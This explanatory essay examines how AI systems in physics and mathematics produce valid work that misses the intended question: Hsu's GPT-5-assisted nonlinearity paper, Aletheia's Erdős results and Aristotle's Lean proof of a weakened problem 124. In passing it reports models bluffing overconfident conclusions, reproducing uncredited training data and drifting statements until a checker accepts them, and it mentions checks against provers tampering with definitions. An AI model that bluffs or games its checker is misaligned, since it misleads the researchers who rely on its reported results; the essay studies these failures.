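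Hsu had other evidence, from his 2014 paper, that distant wave packets become entangled instantly. Diósi replies that the nonlinearity in that paper was itself nonlocal, so the result does not apply to Weinberg's local term. Two initially unentangled spins, one held by Alice and the other by Bob, illustrate his point. If each spin has the Hamiltonian λ⟨Z⟩Z, where ⟨Z⟩ is that spin's own average, the spins evolve separately and stay unentangled. If the coefficient in Bob's Hamiltonian depended on Alice's average instead, she could influence his spin from a distance, but the spins would still not become entangled, because the coefficient would only be a number multiplying Bob's operator.

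### Covariance and faster-than-light signals

Diósi accepts that nonlinear theories can allow signals, and in *Nonlinear Schrödinger Equation in Foundations* (2016) he calls Gisin's result the best-known anomaly of such theories. He objects to inferring a loss of covariance from the existence of signals. Gisin's signals come from measuring one half of an entangled pair, and they do not require any commutator at spacelike separation to become non-zero.

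Covariance and the absence of faster-than-light signals are different properties. A theory forbids such signals if nothing Alice does can change the statistics of Bob's measurements before light could reach him. The ordinary equation for sound in air allows no signal faster than light, but it is not covariant because it singles out observers at rest relative to the air. Diósi's example of the opposite case is semiclassical gravity, in which the average energy of quantum matter generates an ordinary gravitational field. He considers its nonlinear evolution covariant, but on his reading of Gisin, it would permit faster-than-light signals once one adds measurements that collapse the quantum state.

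Part of the dispute is therefore about whether the test should include measurements. Diósi leaves them out and examines only the nonlinear evolution. Including them changes the answer for the singlet pair in which Alice measures along a tilted axis and Bob's spin then starts to turn. Suppose her measurement collapses the state along a whole slice at once. In one slicing, this happens when Bob's clock reads 0, and in another when it reads 0.5 ħ/λ. If Bob measures Y when his clock reads 1.11 ħ/λ, the first slicing predicts an average of about 0.71. The second predicts about 0.54, because his spin has had less time to turn. The prediction depends on the slicing, so covariance fails as well. In linear quantum mechanics, Alice's measurement leaves Bob's statistics unchanged, whenever it happens.

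Oppenheim therefore has good reason to say that Weinberg's theory violates relativity, and Diósi has good reason to say that its evolution equation does not. They also disagree about what kind of mistake the paper makes. Oppenheim sees a mismatch between the question and the condition, because the condition does not settle whether a nonlinear theory is compatible with relativity. Diósi thinks the question and the condition are both right, but that Hsu reached a false conclusion by an invalid argument.

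Hsu's wording gives each of them some support. The article's central question is about "relativistic covariance", which, taken literally, is the property Diósi tests. But it also cites Gisin and Polchinski in support, and their conclusion was about signalling between entangled systems. Hsu seems to have wanted a condition covering both problems. Oppenheim's reading fits that aim better, though it relies on reconstructing what Hsu meant.

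### The Torre–Varadarajan objection and Hsu's replies

Kajuri takes a position between the two, finding the condition limited but useful. He also raises an objection that neither of them makes. In a 1999 paper, Torre and Varadarajan studied the simplest quantum field, one without interactions, in spacetimes of more than two dimensions. They showed that, in general, no unitary operator on the usual space of states can carry the field from one arbitrary slice to another. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation assumes that such evolution makes sense, so Kajuri thinks the physics paper may rest on a flawed premise. He allows that a version that follows the operators rather than the states might survive.

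Hsu replied in the comments under Kajuri's post that the problem is global, arising when many small pushes add up to a large change of slice. Each small push is still well defined, and his condition compares only small pushes. This distinction is reasonable and agrees with Kajuri's own suggestion about operators. The objection also cannot settle the main dispute, because Torre and Varadarajan's result concerns an ordinary linear field and Diósi's proof uses the same equation as Hsu's.

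In a comment under the superposer post, Hsu replied to Oppenheim that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the new conditions, so perhaps the conditions "are more powerful than you think". This does not answer the objection in Oppenheim's manuscript that a linear Hamiltonian with similar nonlocality also fails them. Hsu has a better answer to the charge that the paper was unnecessary. He wrote that physicists are still proposing state-dependent theories, and that it is notoriously hard to prove that none of them can work.

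Hsu writes in the article that nonlinear evolution cannot consistently maintain microcausality. He is more careful on the podcast, where he calls the assumption "questionable" and says that "we can't be sure" of it. This is close to what Kajuri thought the article should have admitted. Diósi thanks Hsu for a helpful correspondence, but Hsu does not appear to have published a reply to him. The podcast's show notes link to a recorded discussion of AI and theoretical physics with Kajuri and Oppenheim.

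### Who made the error

Oppenheim attributes the mistake to GPT-5. The exchange that led to the condition began when Hsu asked GPT-5 to compare studies of nonlinearity in ordinary quantum mechanics with work that takes quantum fields into account. He had not asked for a test. After summarizing his 2014 paper, GPT-5 offered to show why evolution that depends nonlinearly on the overall state "cannot remain foliation independent without collapsing back to linear dynamics". Hsu told it to go ahead, and it wrote out the equations.

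The conclusion that Diósi disputes therefore came from GPT-5, which stated it before deriving anything. It was stronger than the equations support, which rule out some nonlinear terms but, if Diósi is right, do not rule out Weinberg's local term.

The article's acknowledgement mentions mainly checking and formatting, so it gives readers little idea of how much the models contributed. In the abstract of his companion article, Hsu says he used them extensively to "perform calculations, find errors, and generate the finished paper". On the podcast he says he can't take credit for the key equation, and that the models also worked out how a nonlinear term responds to a push, a result he then checked. Gary Ruben, a commenter on Woit's post, found the difference between the acknowledgement and these accounts surprising and thought it might break the journal's rules. The difference may also have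 affected the review, because a referee who had only the acknowledgement to go on would have assumed that an experienced physicist had chosen the test himself.

Hsu had a much larger part in the argument that microcausality breaks down. On the podcast he presents the doubt as his own and supports it with the 2014 paper, saying that a term like Weinberg's would instantly entangle distant objects. If Diósi is right, Hsu applied a result about nonlocal terms to a local one. The argument passed the verifier models' checks, but those models also helped to produce the manuscript, so it is unclear whether Hsu or a model first wrote the passage. Commenting under the same post, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder says that human authors in this field also confuse nonlocality with nonlinearity, and that hundreds of published papers contain mistakes of this type. She offers no count, but humans can clearly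 make this mistake too. Even GPT-5's opening claim may come partly from Hsu's 2014 paper, which he had just given it to read.

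## Seven hundred Erdős problems given to a Gemini research agent

The argument over Hsu's condition concerns a single answer, so we can't tell from it how often AI systems answer a different question. Measuring that requires giving a system many questions and grading each answer twice, once for whether the reasoning holds and once for whether it settles what the asker wanted to know. Feng and colleagues came close to this in December 2025, when they ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Their graders accepted 63 of its answers as valid mathematics, but 50 of those missed the intended question.

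### What "open" means in the database

Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and left his questions scattered across many sources. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched ErdosProblems.com to collect them, giving each problem its own page with a status and, later, a comment thread. At the end of October 2025 the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them listed as open.

Roughly, the label "open" means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years earlier.

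The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been searching for such lost solutions by hand. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he typed a problem into ChatGPT and got a reference. He then teamed up with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and with GPT-5 they found published solutions to ten problems that the site did not mark as solved, and partial results on ten more. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they describe the work as "locating previously published solutions" and point out that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that were already solved.

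When OpenAI announced the ten results in October 2025, Bloom said on X that the announcement was seriously misleading. GPT-5 had found other people's proofs in papers he did not know about. The search was still useful to anyone who wanted to know whether a statement was true. But a reader who took "open" to mean that nobody had solved the problem would wrongly credit GPT-5 with ten discoveries.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

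The announcement drew attention to Bloom's site, and within weeks Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on every problem the site still listed as open. Aletheia's generator, verifier and reviser all run on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that explores several ideas in parallel. All three work in ordinary mathematical prose, so the verifier reads a proof much as a referee would.

The designers separated the verifier from the generator because they had noticed that a model can find flaws in a finished proof that it missed while writing it. They suggest in their paper that training may encourage a model to bluff, or that a long train of thought may make a wrong conclusion look well supported. The design also lets Aletheia stop without giving an answer. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60 per cent, and more than 82 per cent of those answers were right.

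It did much worse on the Erdős problems. Between 2 and 9 December the verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians on the team, most working outside their specialities, cut these to 27. The team's specialists then examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new. Twelve of the 212 answers received no clear verdict, some because the question was open-ended. The remaining 200 divide as follows.

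| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

An answer that passed the AI verifier therefore had about a one in fifteen chance of being what the asker wanted. A perfect proof checker that then removed every invalid argument would have raised that chance only to about one in five, because 50 of the 63 remaining answers (79 per cent) would still have missed the intended question.

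The non-specialists seem to have caught most of these mismatches. Since 63 answers were valid and only 27 reached the specialists, at least 36 valid answers must have dropped out in the first round. The non-specialists could probably catch the mismatches because a misreading often made the problem trivial, which a mathematician from another field can see.

The counts are less exact than they look. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth rejected it because one important step relied on "standard comparison theorems" without giving details. They still disagreed after debating it, so the team used the output of another run for that problem. No one graded the other 488 problems, so the study cannot show how many good answers the agent missed or discarded.

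The figure of 79 per cent reflects the difficulty of the intended problems as well as how the agent reads them, so it does not show that Aletheia misreads four questions in five. Real solutions to open problems are rare, so even occasional misreadings can account for most of the valid proofs. Suppose that bad wording or a missing definition makes 60 of the 700 problems easy, and that an agent solves 50 of those and 2 per cent of the other 640, or about 13. These invented rates reproduce the study's result, although fewer than one problem in ten is flawed. If the same agent could solve 80 per cent of the 640, its 50 mismatches would make up only 9 per cent of its valid answers.

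### Missing conventions and faulty statements

Most of the mismatches Feng and colleagues had to resolve came from definitions missing from Aletheia's prompts. A missing definition can reverse an answer, as with the two meanings of "convolution". When a sequence of all 1s is combined with itself, the additive version counts the pairs of positive whole numbers that add up to *n*. There are *n* − 1 of these, so the result grows without limit. The multiplicative version, called Dirichlet convolution, counts the divisors of *n* and returns to 2 at every prime. The convolution therefore tends to infinity in the additive sense but not in the multiplicative one.

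"Completeness" caused similar trouble. In one common usage, a set of whole numbers is complete if every large enough number is a sum of distinct members of the set, and strongly complete if this remains true after removing any finite number of members. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) are complete because every number has a binary expansion, but they are not strongly complete, because without the 1 every sum is even. A proof that uses the weaker meaning can therefore be correct without answering a question about the stronger one.

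In other cases the problem statement itself was wrong. The site dropped conditions from some problems when copying them, and Erdős himself left conditions out of others, such as an upper limit in problem 728. Such omissions tend to make a problem too easy.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a missing condition matters. Problem 654 asks whether, among *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia's counterexample puts half the points on the vertical axis, at plus and minus powers of 3, and half on the horizontal axis, at plus and minus powers of 2. From any point on one axis, the points on the other axis form mirror pairs at equal distances, so those *n*/2 points contribute only *n*/4 distances. The points on the same axis contribute fewer than *n*/2, so the total is less than 3*n*/4. A circle through four of the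 points would require a power of 3 to equal a power of 2, which is impossible for the powers used.

Older papers by Erdős ask a related question that also forbids three points on a line, and this construction puts half of its points on one line. Feng and colleagues counted it as a partial solution, among the 13 meaningfully correct answers out of 63. A stricter grader might have called it a mismatch, but that would only lower the count to 12.

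### Problem 75

Feng and colleagues give their fullest account of problem 75, which concerns graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some pairs. Its chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour every vertex so that joined vertices differ. An independent set is a group of vertices with no two joined. If *k* colours are enough for *n* vertices, some colour covers at least *n*/*k* of them, and those vertices form an independent set. A finite graph that needs few colours must therefore contain a large independent set.

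The problem asks whether an infinite graph can need uncountably many colours even though all its finite parts have large independent sets. The site's wording requires the graph to have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than the number of whole numbers. It also requires that, for every ε > 0, every sufficiently large finite part with *n* vertices contain an independent set of more than *n*^(1−ε) vertices.

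Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides graphs with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any part that needs many colours must be very large. In one such graph, a part needing *k* colours has at least 2^(2^(*k*−3)) vertices, so a part with *n* vertices needs at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 colours. A part with 65,536 vertices, for example, needs at most 7 colours, so at least a seventh of its vertices form an independent set. As *n* grows, *n*/(log₂ log₂ *n* + 3) eventually exceeds *n*^(1−ε) for any ε > 0, which completes the proof.

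A different internal model tackled a stronger version, which asks for independent sets that contain a fixed fraction of the *n* vertices. It used a graph whose vertices are pairs (*x*, *y*) from a very large ordered collection, with *x* before *y*, and in which (*x*, *y*) is joined to (*y*, *z*). To find a large independent set among any *n* of these pairs, one can colour each element red or blue by a coin toss and keep the pairs whose first element is red and second is blue. No two joined pairs can both survive, because the element they share would have to be both colours. Each pair survives with probability 1/4, so the average number of survivors is *n*/4, and some set of tosses must leave at least that many. The model's proof that the graph needs enough colours contained an invalid step, which the mathematicians repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom about infinite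 sets.

The team later found essentially the same argument in a paper from 1982. They searched the model's logs to see whether it had rediscovered the proof or reproduced it from its training data, but could not tell for certain. They then learned from outside experts that the site's version of the problem was not the question Erdős had meant to ask.

The intended version appears in the same 1982 paper, *On Almost Bipartite Large Chromatic Graphs*, where Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi (1982) ask for a graph that has ℵ₁ vertices as well as chromatic number ℵ₁. Both AI answers relied on the number of vertices being unrestricted. The second model's graph has more than ℵ₁ vertices, and the theorem that Aletheia quoted sets no limit on their number. Erdős and colleagues had already proved a strong result of this kind without a limit, in which every finite subgraph has an independent set containing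 nearly half its vertices. For graphs with ℵ₁ vertices, they could report only that one natural candidate, the Specker graph, does not work.

Erdős repeated the question in two 1995 papers, one of which left out the condition on the number of vertices. The site copied that version accurately but also credited the problem to the 1982 paper, which includes the condition. Comparing the three papers when the entry was made could have revealed the omission.

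Several sensible checks would have missed this error. The proof was correct, and the problem was not trivial, since the answer depended on a recent research theorem. Comparing the site's wording with the 1995 paper it came from would have confirmed the faulty version. Problem 124 had a similar flaw shortly before, but its solution was so simple that it revealed the flaw.

### Whether the agent was at fault

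Aletheia answered the questions it received. Nobody gave it the site's definitions, and it settled problem 75 exactly as the page stated it. One could fairly attribute many of the 50 mismatches to the people who prepared the prompts, to Bloom's site or to Erdős.

That defence seems right for problem 75. A human expert who knew only the page might well have given the same answer, and Erdős himself left out the condition. The defence is weaker where a term had two legitimate meanings. A number theorist who meets an undefined "convolution" in an open problem can ask which meaning the author intended, or notice that one makes the problem too easy to have stayed open. An agent could also help the reader by stating its interpretation or answering under both. Aletheia did something like this on problem 654, where it mentioned the extra condition about three points on a line and tried that version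 too, though its argument for that version was wrong.

The study does not show how far the agent was to blame for the mismatches. The team did not give the same bare statements to human mathematicians, so there is no human error rate to compare. They also did not report running the agent again with the definitions included. That would presumably have removed many mismatches, but it might not have produced more correct answers, because the properly stated problems might have been too hard for the agent. If definitions had eliminated 30 of the 50 mismatches and Aletheia had then failed on all 30 problems, there would still have been 13 meaningfully correct answers, but out of 33 valid ones, or about two in five. Definitions would not have helped with problem 75.

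### Known results mistaken for new ones

Only four of the 13 meaningfully correct answers appear to be new, those to problems 652, 654, 1040 and 1051. In their paper on the agent, Feng and colleagues rate the novelty of the first three as negligible and that of the last as minor. For five of the other nine problems, Aletheia found an existing solution in the literature. For the remaining four, it produced a proof, but people later found that the result was already known.

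Aletheia's solution to Problem 1051 was a real success. The problem asks whether the sum 1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + … is always irrational when *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, … is an increasing sequence of whole numbers that grows extremely fast. Aletheia supposed that the sum was a fraction with denominator *q*. The terms from the *n*th onwards, added together and multiplied by *q* and by the product of *a*₁ to *aₙ*, must then give a positive whole number, so they add up to at least 1/(*q* *a*₁*a*₂…*aₙ*). Aletheia showed that the sequence grows so fast that they add up to less than this once *n* is large enough, which is a contradiction. Aletheia, Gemini Deep Think and several mathematicians later generalized the result in a research paper.

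The team found it surprisingly hard to establish which solutions were new. The number of apparently new solutions, once nine, fell as they searched the literature, again when they showed the results privately to outside experts, and again after they published. None of these reductions came from an error in a proof. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that includes data accessed in September 2026, still gives an earlier split of five new solutions and eight known ones.

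Some earlier solutions were where few people would look. Problem 1089 asks how many points in *d*-dimensional space guarantee a given number of distinct distances. A 1981 paper answers it in a remark, though its authors apparently didn't know that Erdős had asked. Aletheia never opened that paper during its run, but it repeatedly mentioned the sequel. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely a case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without credit. For problem 659, they found nearly the same construction in a 2014 blog post.

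People outside the team made similar mistakes. Problem 333 briefly attracted attention on social media as the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI, but Aletheia had already traced the answer to a 1977 theorem by Donald Newman and Erdős, published before Erdős posed the problem. Problem 397 had been nominally open since 1980, but an old Chinese olympiad selection question turned out to answer it, and someone on a forum where contestants discussed the exam had complained that the question was too easy.

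The team included these nine among the 13 because a known result can still answer the intended question. But Feng and colleagues describe deciding what was already known, and whether an answer addressed the intended problem, as the longest and most arduous part of the work, harder than checking the proofs. This is their judgment, since they did not publish timings, but the shrinking count of new results supports it. They add that formal proofs would not have removed the difficulty.

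They suspect that such duplication is unusually common with Erdős problems because many of the solutions are too simple to attract attention if a person finds them. Terence Tao, a mathematician who keeps a public list of AI contributions to these problems, similarly warns that many of the easier ones have never been studied seriously, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. A problem posed fifty years ago may therefore never have been attempted.

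Searching the literature has still been one of the most productive uses of AI on the site. According to Scientific American, as quoted by Human Progress, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" after October 2025, mostly by finding existing work.

### Newer models and corrected wording

Nobody appears to have published a second run of the same 700 problems with a newer model, but later systems have solved hard problems. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) notes that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's planar unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. If models solve more of the intended problems, mismatches should make up a smaller share of their valid answers, even if they misread questions as often as before.

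Automatic problem selection could have the opposite effect. The proof in that paper came from AutoMath, software that searches for open problems, queues them and attempts them without a person supplying them. A system that keeps whatever it can solve will tend to collect problems that are easy because their statements omit a condition.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a September 2026 benchmark that Bloom co-wrote, gives agents a selection of open Erdős problems as formal statements in Lean. An agent then cannot choose between two meanings of "convolution", but the people who write the statement still have to choose the right one.

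Repairs to the database have been piecemeal. Tao describes how the site's users reconstructed the misworded problem 728 and an AI system then solved their version. Feng and colleagues said they would propose revised statements for the 50 problems where a valid answer had missed the intended question. *Problem #75*, a copy of the database entry on another website dated 13 January 2026, still lacked the condition on the number of vertices. By 5 February, Feng and colleagues were calling that wording "originally listed", so Bloom had probably changed it. It is unclear how many other entries he has corrected.

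## A machine-checked proof of a misstated problem

Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary prose, so mathematicians had to read them to find the invalid ones. A computer can check proofs written in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Every step of the proof is valid, but the theorem it proved is much easier than the conjecture that Erdős and three colleagues published in 1996.

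### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms or from earlier theorems. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which exposes any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing part of a proof. *Formal Conjectures* accepts only the three standard axioms and adds tools that detect a prover tampering with the surrounding definitions. A bug in the kernel could in theory let a bad proof through, but a theorem that passes these checks almost certainly follows from the axioms.

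None of these checks concerns the choice of statement. As an invented example, here is one way to write the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2:

```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p < q ∧ q ≤ p + 2
```

In words, for every number *N* there are primes *p* and *q*, with *p* larger than *N* and *q* larger than *p* by at most 2. Lean still accepts the statement without `p < q`, but *q* can equal *p*. A proof then only needs to show that some prime is larger than *N*, which Euclid did more than two thousand years ago.

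Other slips make a statement false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (here, a closed and bounded set of real numbers) attains its maximum. One omits the requirement that the set be non-empty, and it is false because an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum. Another reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". The resulting statement is that for every point there is some point where the function's value is at least as large, rather than that a single point has a value at least as large as all the others. The proof is trivial because each point can be paired with itself.

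A statement can also mislead because of the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A contributor to *Formal Conjectures* defined a polynomial with only odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of every power to be odd. But a Mathlib polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true.

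An axiom report cannot reveal such problems. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a disproof of one form of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture with a clean report. According to the package's notes, its theorem is weaker than a problem with a very similar name, which requires the number of unit distances to exceed *n* by a fixed power. The report could be clean for either theorem.

Software engineers who prove programs correct have long had the same difficulty. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) cites the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, who had to revise their formal specification extensively to make it match the behaviour they intended.

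### The two versions of problem 124

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27, …, those of 4 are 1, 4, 16, 64, …, and those of 7 are 1, 7, 49, 343, …. Is every large enough whole number a sum of entries from these three lists, using each entry at most once? Problem 124 is this question for any finite set of bases *d*, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

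Erdős asked the question in this form in two problem collections in 1997. Burr, Erdös and colleagues (1996) had already conjectured something more demanding in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a documentation page for *Formal Conjectures*, now states both versions in Lean.

| | Version Aristotle proved | Version of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the fractions | They add up to at least 1 | They add up to at least 1 |
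| Common factor of the bases | Any | None greater than 1 |
| Powers available from each base *d* | 1, *d*, *d*², … | Only *d*ᵏ, *d*ᵏ⁺¹, …, for any chosen *k* ≥ 1 |
| Claim | Every large enough whole number is a sum | Every large enough whole number is a sum |

The 1s make the left-hand version easy. Merging the lists in increasing order, with repeats kept, gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By Brown's criterion, if the terms used so far add up to *S* and can make every number from 0 to *S*, and the next term, *x*, is at most *S* + 1, then including *x* makes every number up to *S* + *x*.

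The criterion always holds here. Take one base *d* and let *d*ᵐ be its smallest unused power. The powers already used from that base add up to (*d*ᵐ − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1) because *x* is the smallest unused term from any base. Adding up over all the bases shows that *S* is at least (*x* − 1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(*d* − 1). That sum is at least 1, so *S* ≥ *x* − 1, as the criterion requires. The argument covers every positive whole number, not only the large ones.

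Without the 1s, the unbroken run of numbers cannot start at 1. With *k* = 1, the bases 3, 4 and 7 give the powers 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on, whose sums miss 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 15, among others. A similar proof would have to find a long enough run among larger numbers and show that it keeps growing. The condition on common factors also becomes necessary because if all the bases were even, for example, every sum would be even too.

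Google DeepMind's page credits the 1996 paper with proving the case of 3, 4 and 7, but states the result in a form that includes the 1s. That version follows directly from Brown's criterion, so either the four mathematicians overlooked a very short proof or the page also left out their condition.

### How people found the difference

Harmonic describes Aristotle as a system that takes a problem in ordinary language, states it in Lean, solves it and returns a verified answer. For problem 124, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave Aristotle a statement from *Formal Conjectures*, and it found a proof within hours. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev wrote on X that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

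In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked on the morning of 30 November whether the result was a big deal. Forty-one minutes after the thread began, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that something seemed to be wrong with the formal version and that he wanted someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement before everyone got excited. Within three hours of the first message, he had linked to an explanation by Bloom, who wrote that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem, that Aristotle had solved the easier one, and that its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one.

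There were two separate faults. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its Lean statement at first included an unintended extra hypothesis, which could have weakened the theorem, but Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. The second fault, which made the problem easy, dated from 1997 and was already in the wording on Bloom's site. Consistent with this, Alexeev said the Lean theorem faithfully formalized a stronger version of the conjecture on the site. As with problem 75, only a comparison with the earlier paper would have revealed the change.

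Whether this was a mismatch depends on what Erdős wanted to know. Bloom speculated that Erdős meant the hard version and miswrote it, but he took the absence of the easy argument from the 1996 paper as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have wondered about the easy version, and Aristotle answered his question. If Erdős meant the hard version, a human expert made the error, and it apparently went unnoticed for 28 years. Bloom had copied the problem onto the site without trying it.

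The 1996 conjecture also does not say whether the set of bases must be finite. *On certain positive integer sequences* reports a remark by Ronald Graham, one of the conjecture's four authors, that it must be. Anyone writing the conjecture in Lean has to choose, and the current formal statement specifies a finite set.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind still listed the harder version only as a conjecture, and no solution has come to light since.

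### How often formal statements miss their originals

Statement fidelity, meaning whether a formal statement matches the intended question, is hard to measure because a theorem can have many good Lean versions. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean without proving them. One system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib, request drafts from another model and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 198 of its translations as well formed. Two language models, acting as judges, approved 131 of these, and three people reviewed the remaining 67. A majority of the reviewers found that 54 of the 67 differed in meaning from the textbook statements, so at least 27 per cent of the agent's accepted translations were unfaithful.

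Lean's error messages were partly responsible for the faulty translations. When GPT-5.2 worked without tools, Lean accepted 54 translations, and the judges rejected 9 of those. When the model could run Lean and read its errors, but had no other tools, Lean accepted 203, and the judges rejected 76. The feedback was useful, since the number of approved translations also rose, from 45 to 127. But an agent that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it may change the statement's meaning.

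Translation errors may already be much rarer with newer models. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, and Lean accepted about 95 per cent of their translations. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of those, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4 of the 54 as translation errors and attributed the rest to mistakes by GPT-5.2 or defective textbook statements. No person checked the review, Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, and nobody examined the translations that GPT-5.2 had approved. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

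Research problems are harder to state, and people make mistakes with them too. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* that human reviewers had approved found at least 14 unfaithful to the original problems. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, so a prover could get credit without solving the intended problem.

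The collection's maintainers have also classified 291 errors they fixed. In 252 cases the informal text was sound and the formalizer mistranslated it, for instance by leaving out a hypothesis. Another 23 came from conventions the source left unstated, and 16 came from faults in the source itself, which is the category problem 124 belongs to. These figures probably understate the share of errors that come from faulty sources, because a reviewer who compares the Lean statement with its source will find mistranslations but not errors that both contain.

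### Ways to test a formal statement

A common test is to have a person or a model translate the Lean back into prose, then compare the result with the original. This reveals missing hypotheses, but not familiar words that have unfamiliar definitions in Lean. One of Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements is that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's Lean version would read almost the same in English. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis and does not contain the identity. One of the two AI judges and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

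Proving simple consequences is a better way to find such errors. A test requiring *x* + 1 to count as a polynomial with odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 statements written as tests of this kind. These tests catch only errors that affect the consequences someone thought to check, and many of the interesting consequences of an open conjecture are also open.

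Trying small instances can reveal conditions that experts take for granted. Problem 58 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems is whether, given two fairly large sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, some number from one plus some number from the other must be composite. Green meant this for large *N*, but an early Lean version required it for every *N* from 1 upwards. That version was false, because with *N* = 1 both sets can only be {1}, and 1 + 1 = 2 is prime. Trying small numbers would also have given a hint about problem 124. With 3, 4 and 7, every number one tries is a sum, which makes it odd that Erdős asked only about large enough numbers. This method helps less with a question like problem 75, which is about infinite graphs.

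Automatic provers can be used to find suspiciously easy statements. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover, on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and it mostly finds faulty formalizations. But a misstated problem can still be hard, and if the prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the result doesn't show whether the statement is faulty or just difficult. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identified 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems that researchers had been using to compare provers since 2022.

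Another approach is to formalize the problem twice, independently, and try to prove in Lean that each version implies the other. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant of this on 183 pairs of approved translations, all produced by versions of the same agent, and an automatic search proved 113 pairs equivalent. The other 70 remain undecided, because failing to find a proof does not show that two statements differ. Equivalent versions can also share an error from their source. For example, two people who each formalized Erdős's 1997 wording could produce equivalent statements that both include the 1s.

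A prover that writes its own statement can drift towards one it can prove. This is a reason to use a statement that other people fixed beforehand, as OpenAI did for its 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Aristotle's statement for problem 124 also came from other people, but it was still the easy version of the problem.

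## The Navier–Stokes proof that uses an external force

Problem 124 was easier than Erdős probably intended, and nobody noticed until a machine had proved it. The Navier–Stokes problem has no such hidden flaw. Its official statement lists four options, two of which explicitly allow an external force, and OpenAI announced a proof of those two in September 2026. But many specialists had been working on the question without a force, which the proof leaves open. Whether OpenAI answered a different question depends on whether one takes the intended question to be the official one or the one those specialists were working on.

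### The equations and the four options

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid of density 1, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, and p is the pressure. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point, and (u·∇)u is the additional acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves to places where the velocity is different. This nonlinear term can concentrate the motion into smaller, faster whirls. Viscosity counteracts this through the term νΔu, which is the friction that evens out the speeds of neighbouring layers, and ν is its strength. The pressure term ∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low. On the right, f is any external force per unit of mass, such as stirring. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, so as much flows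 into any small region as flows out.

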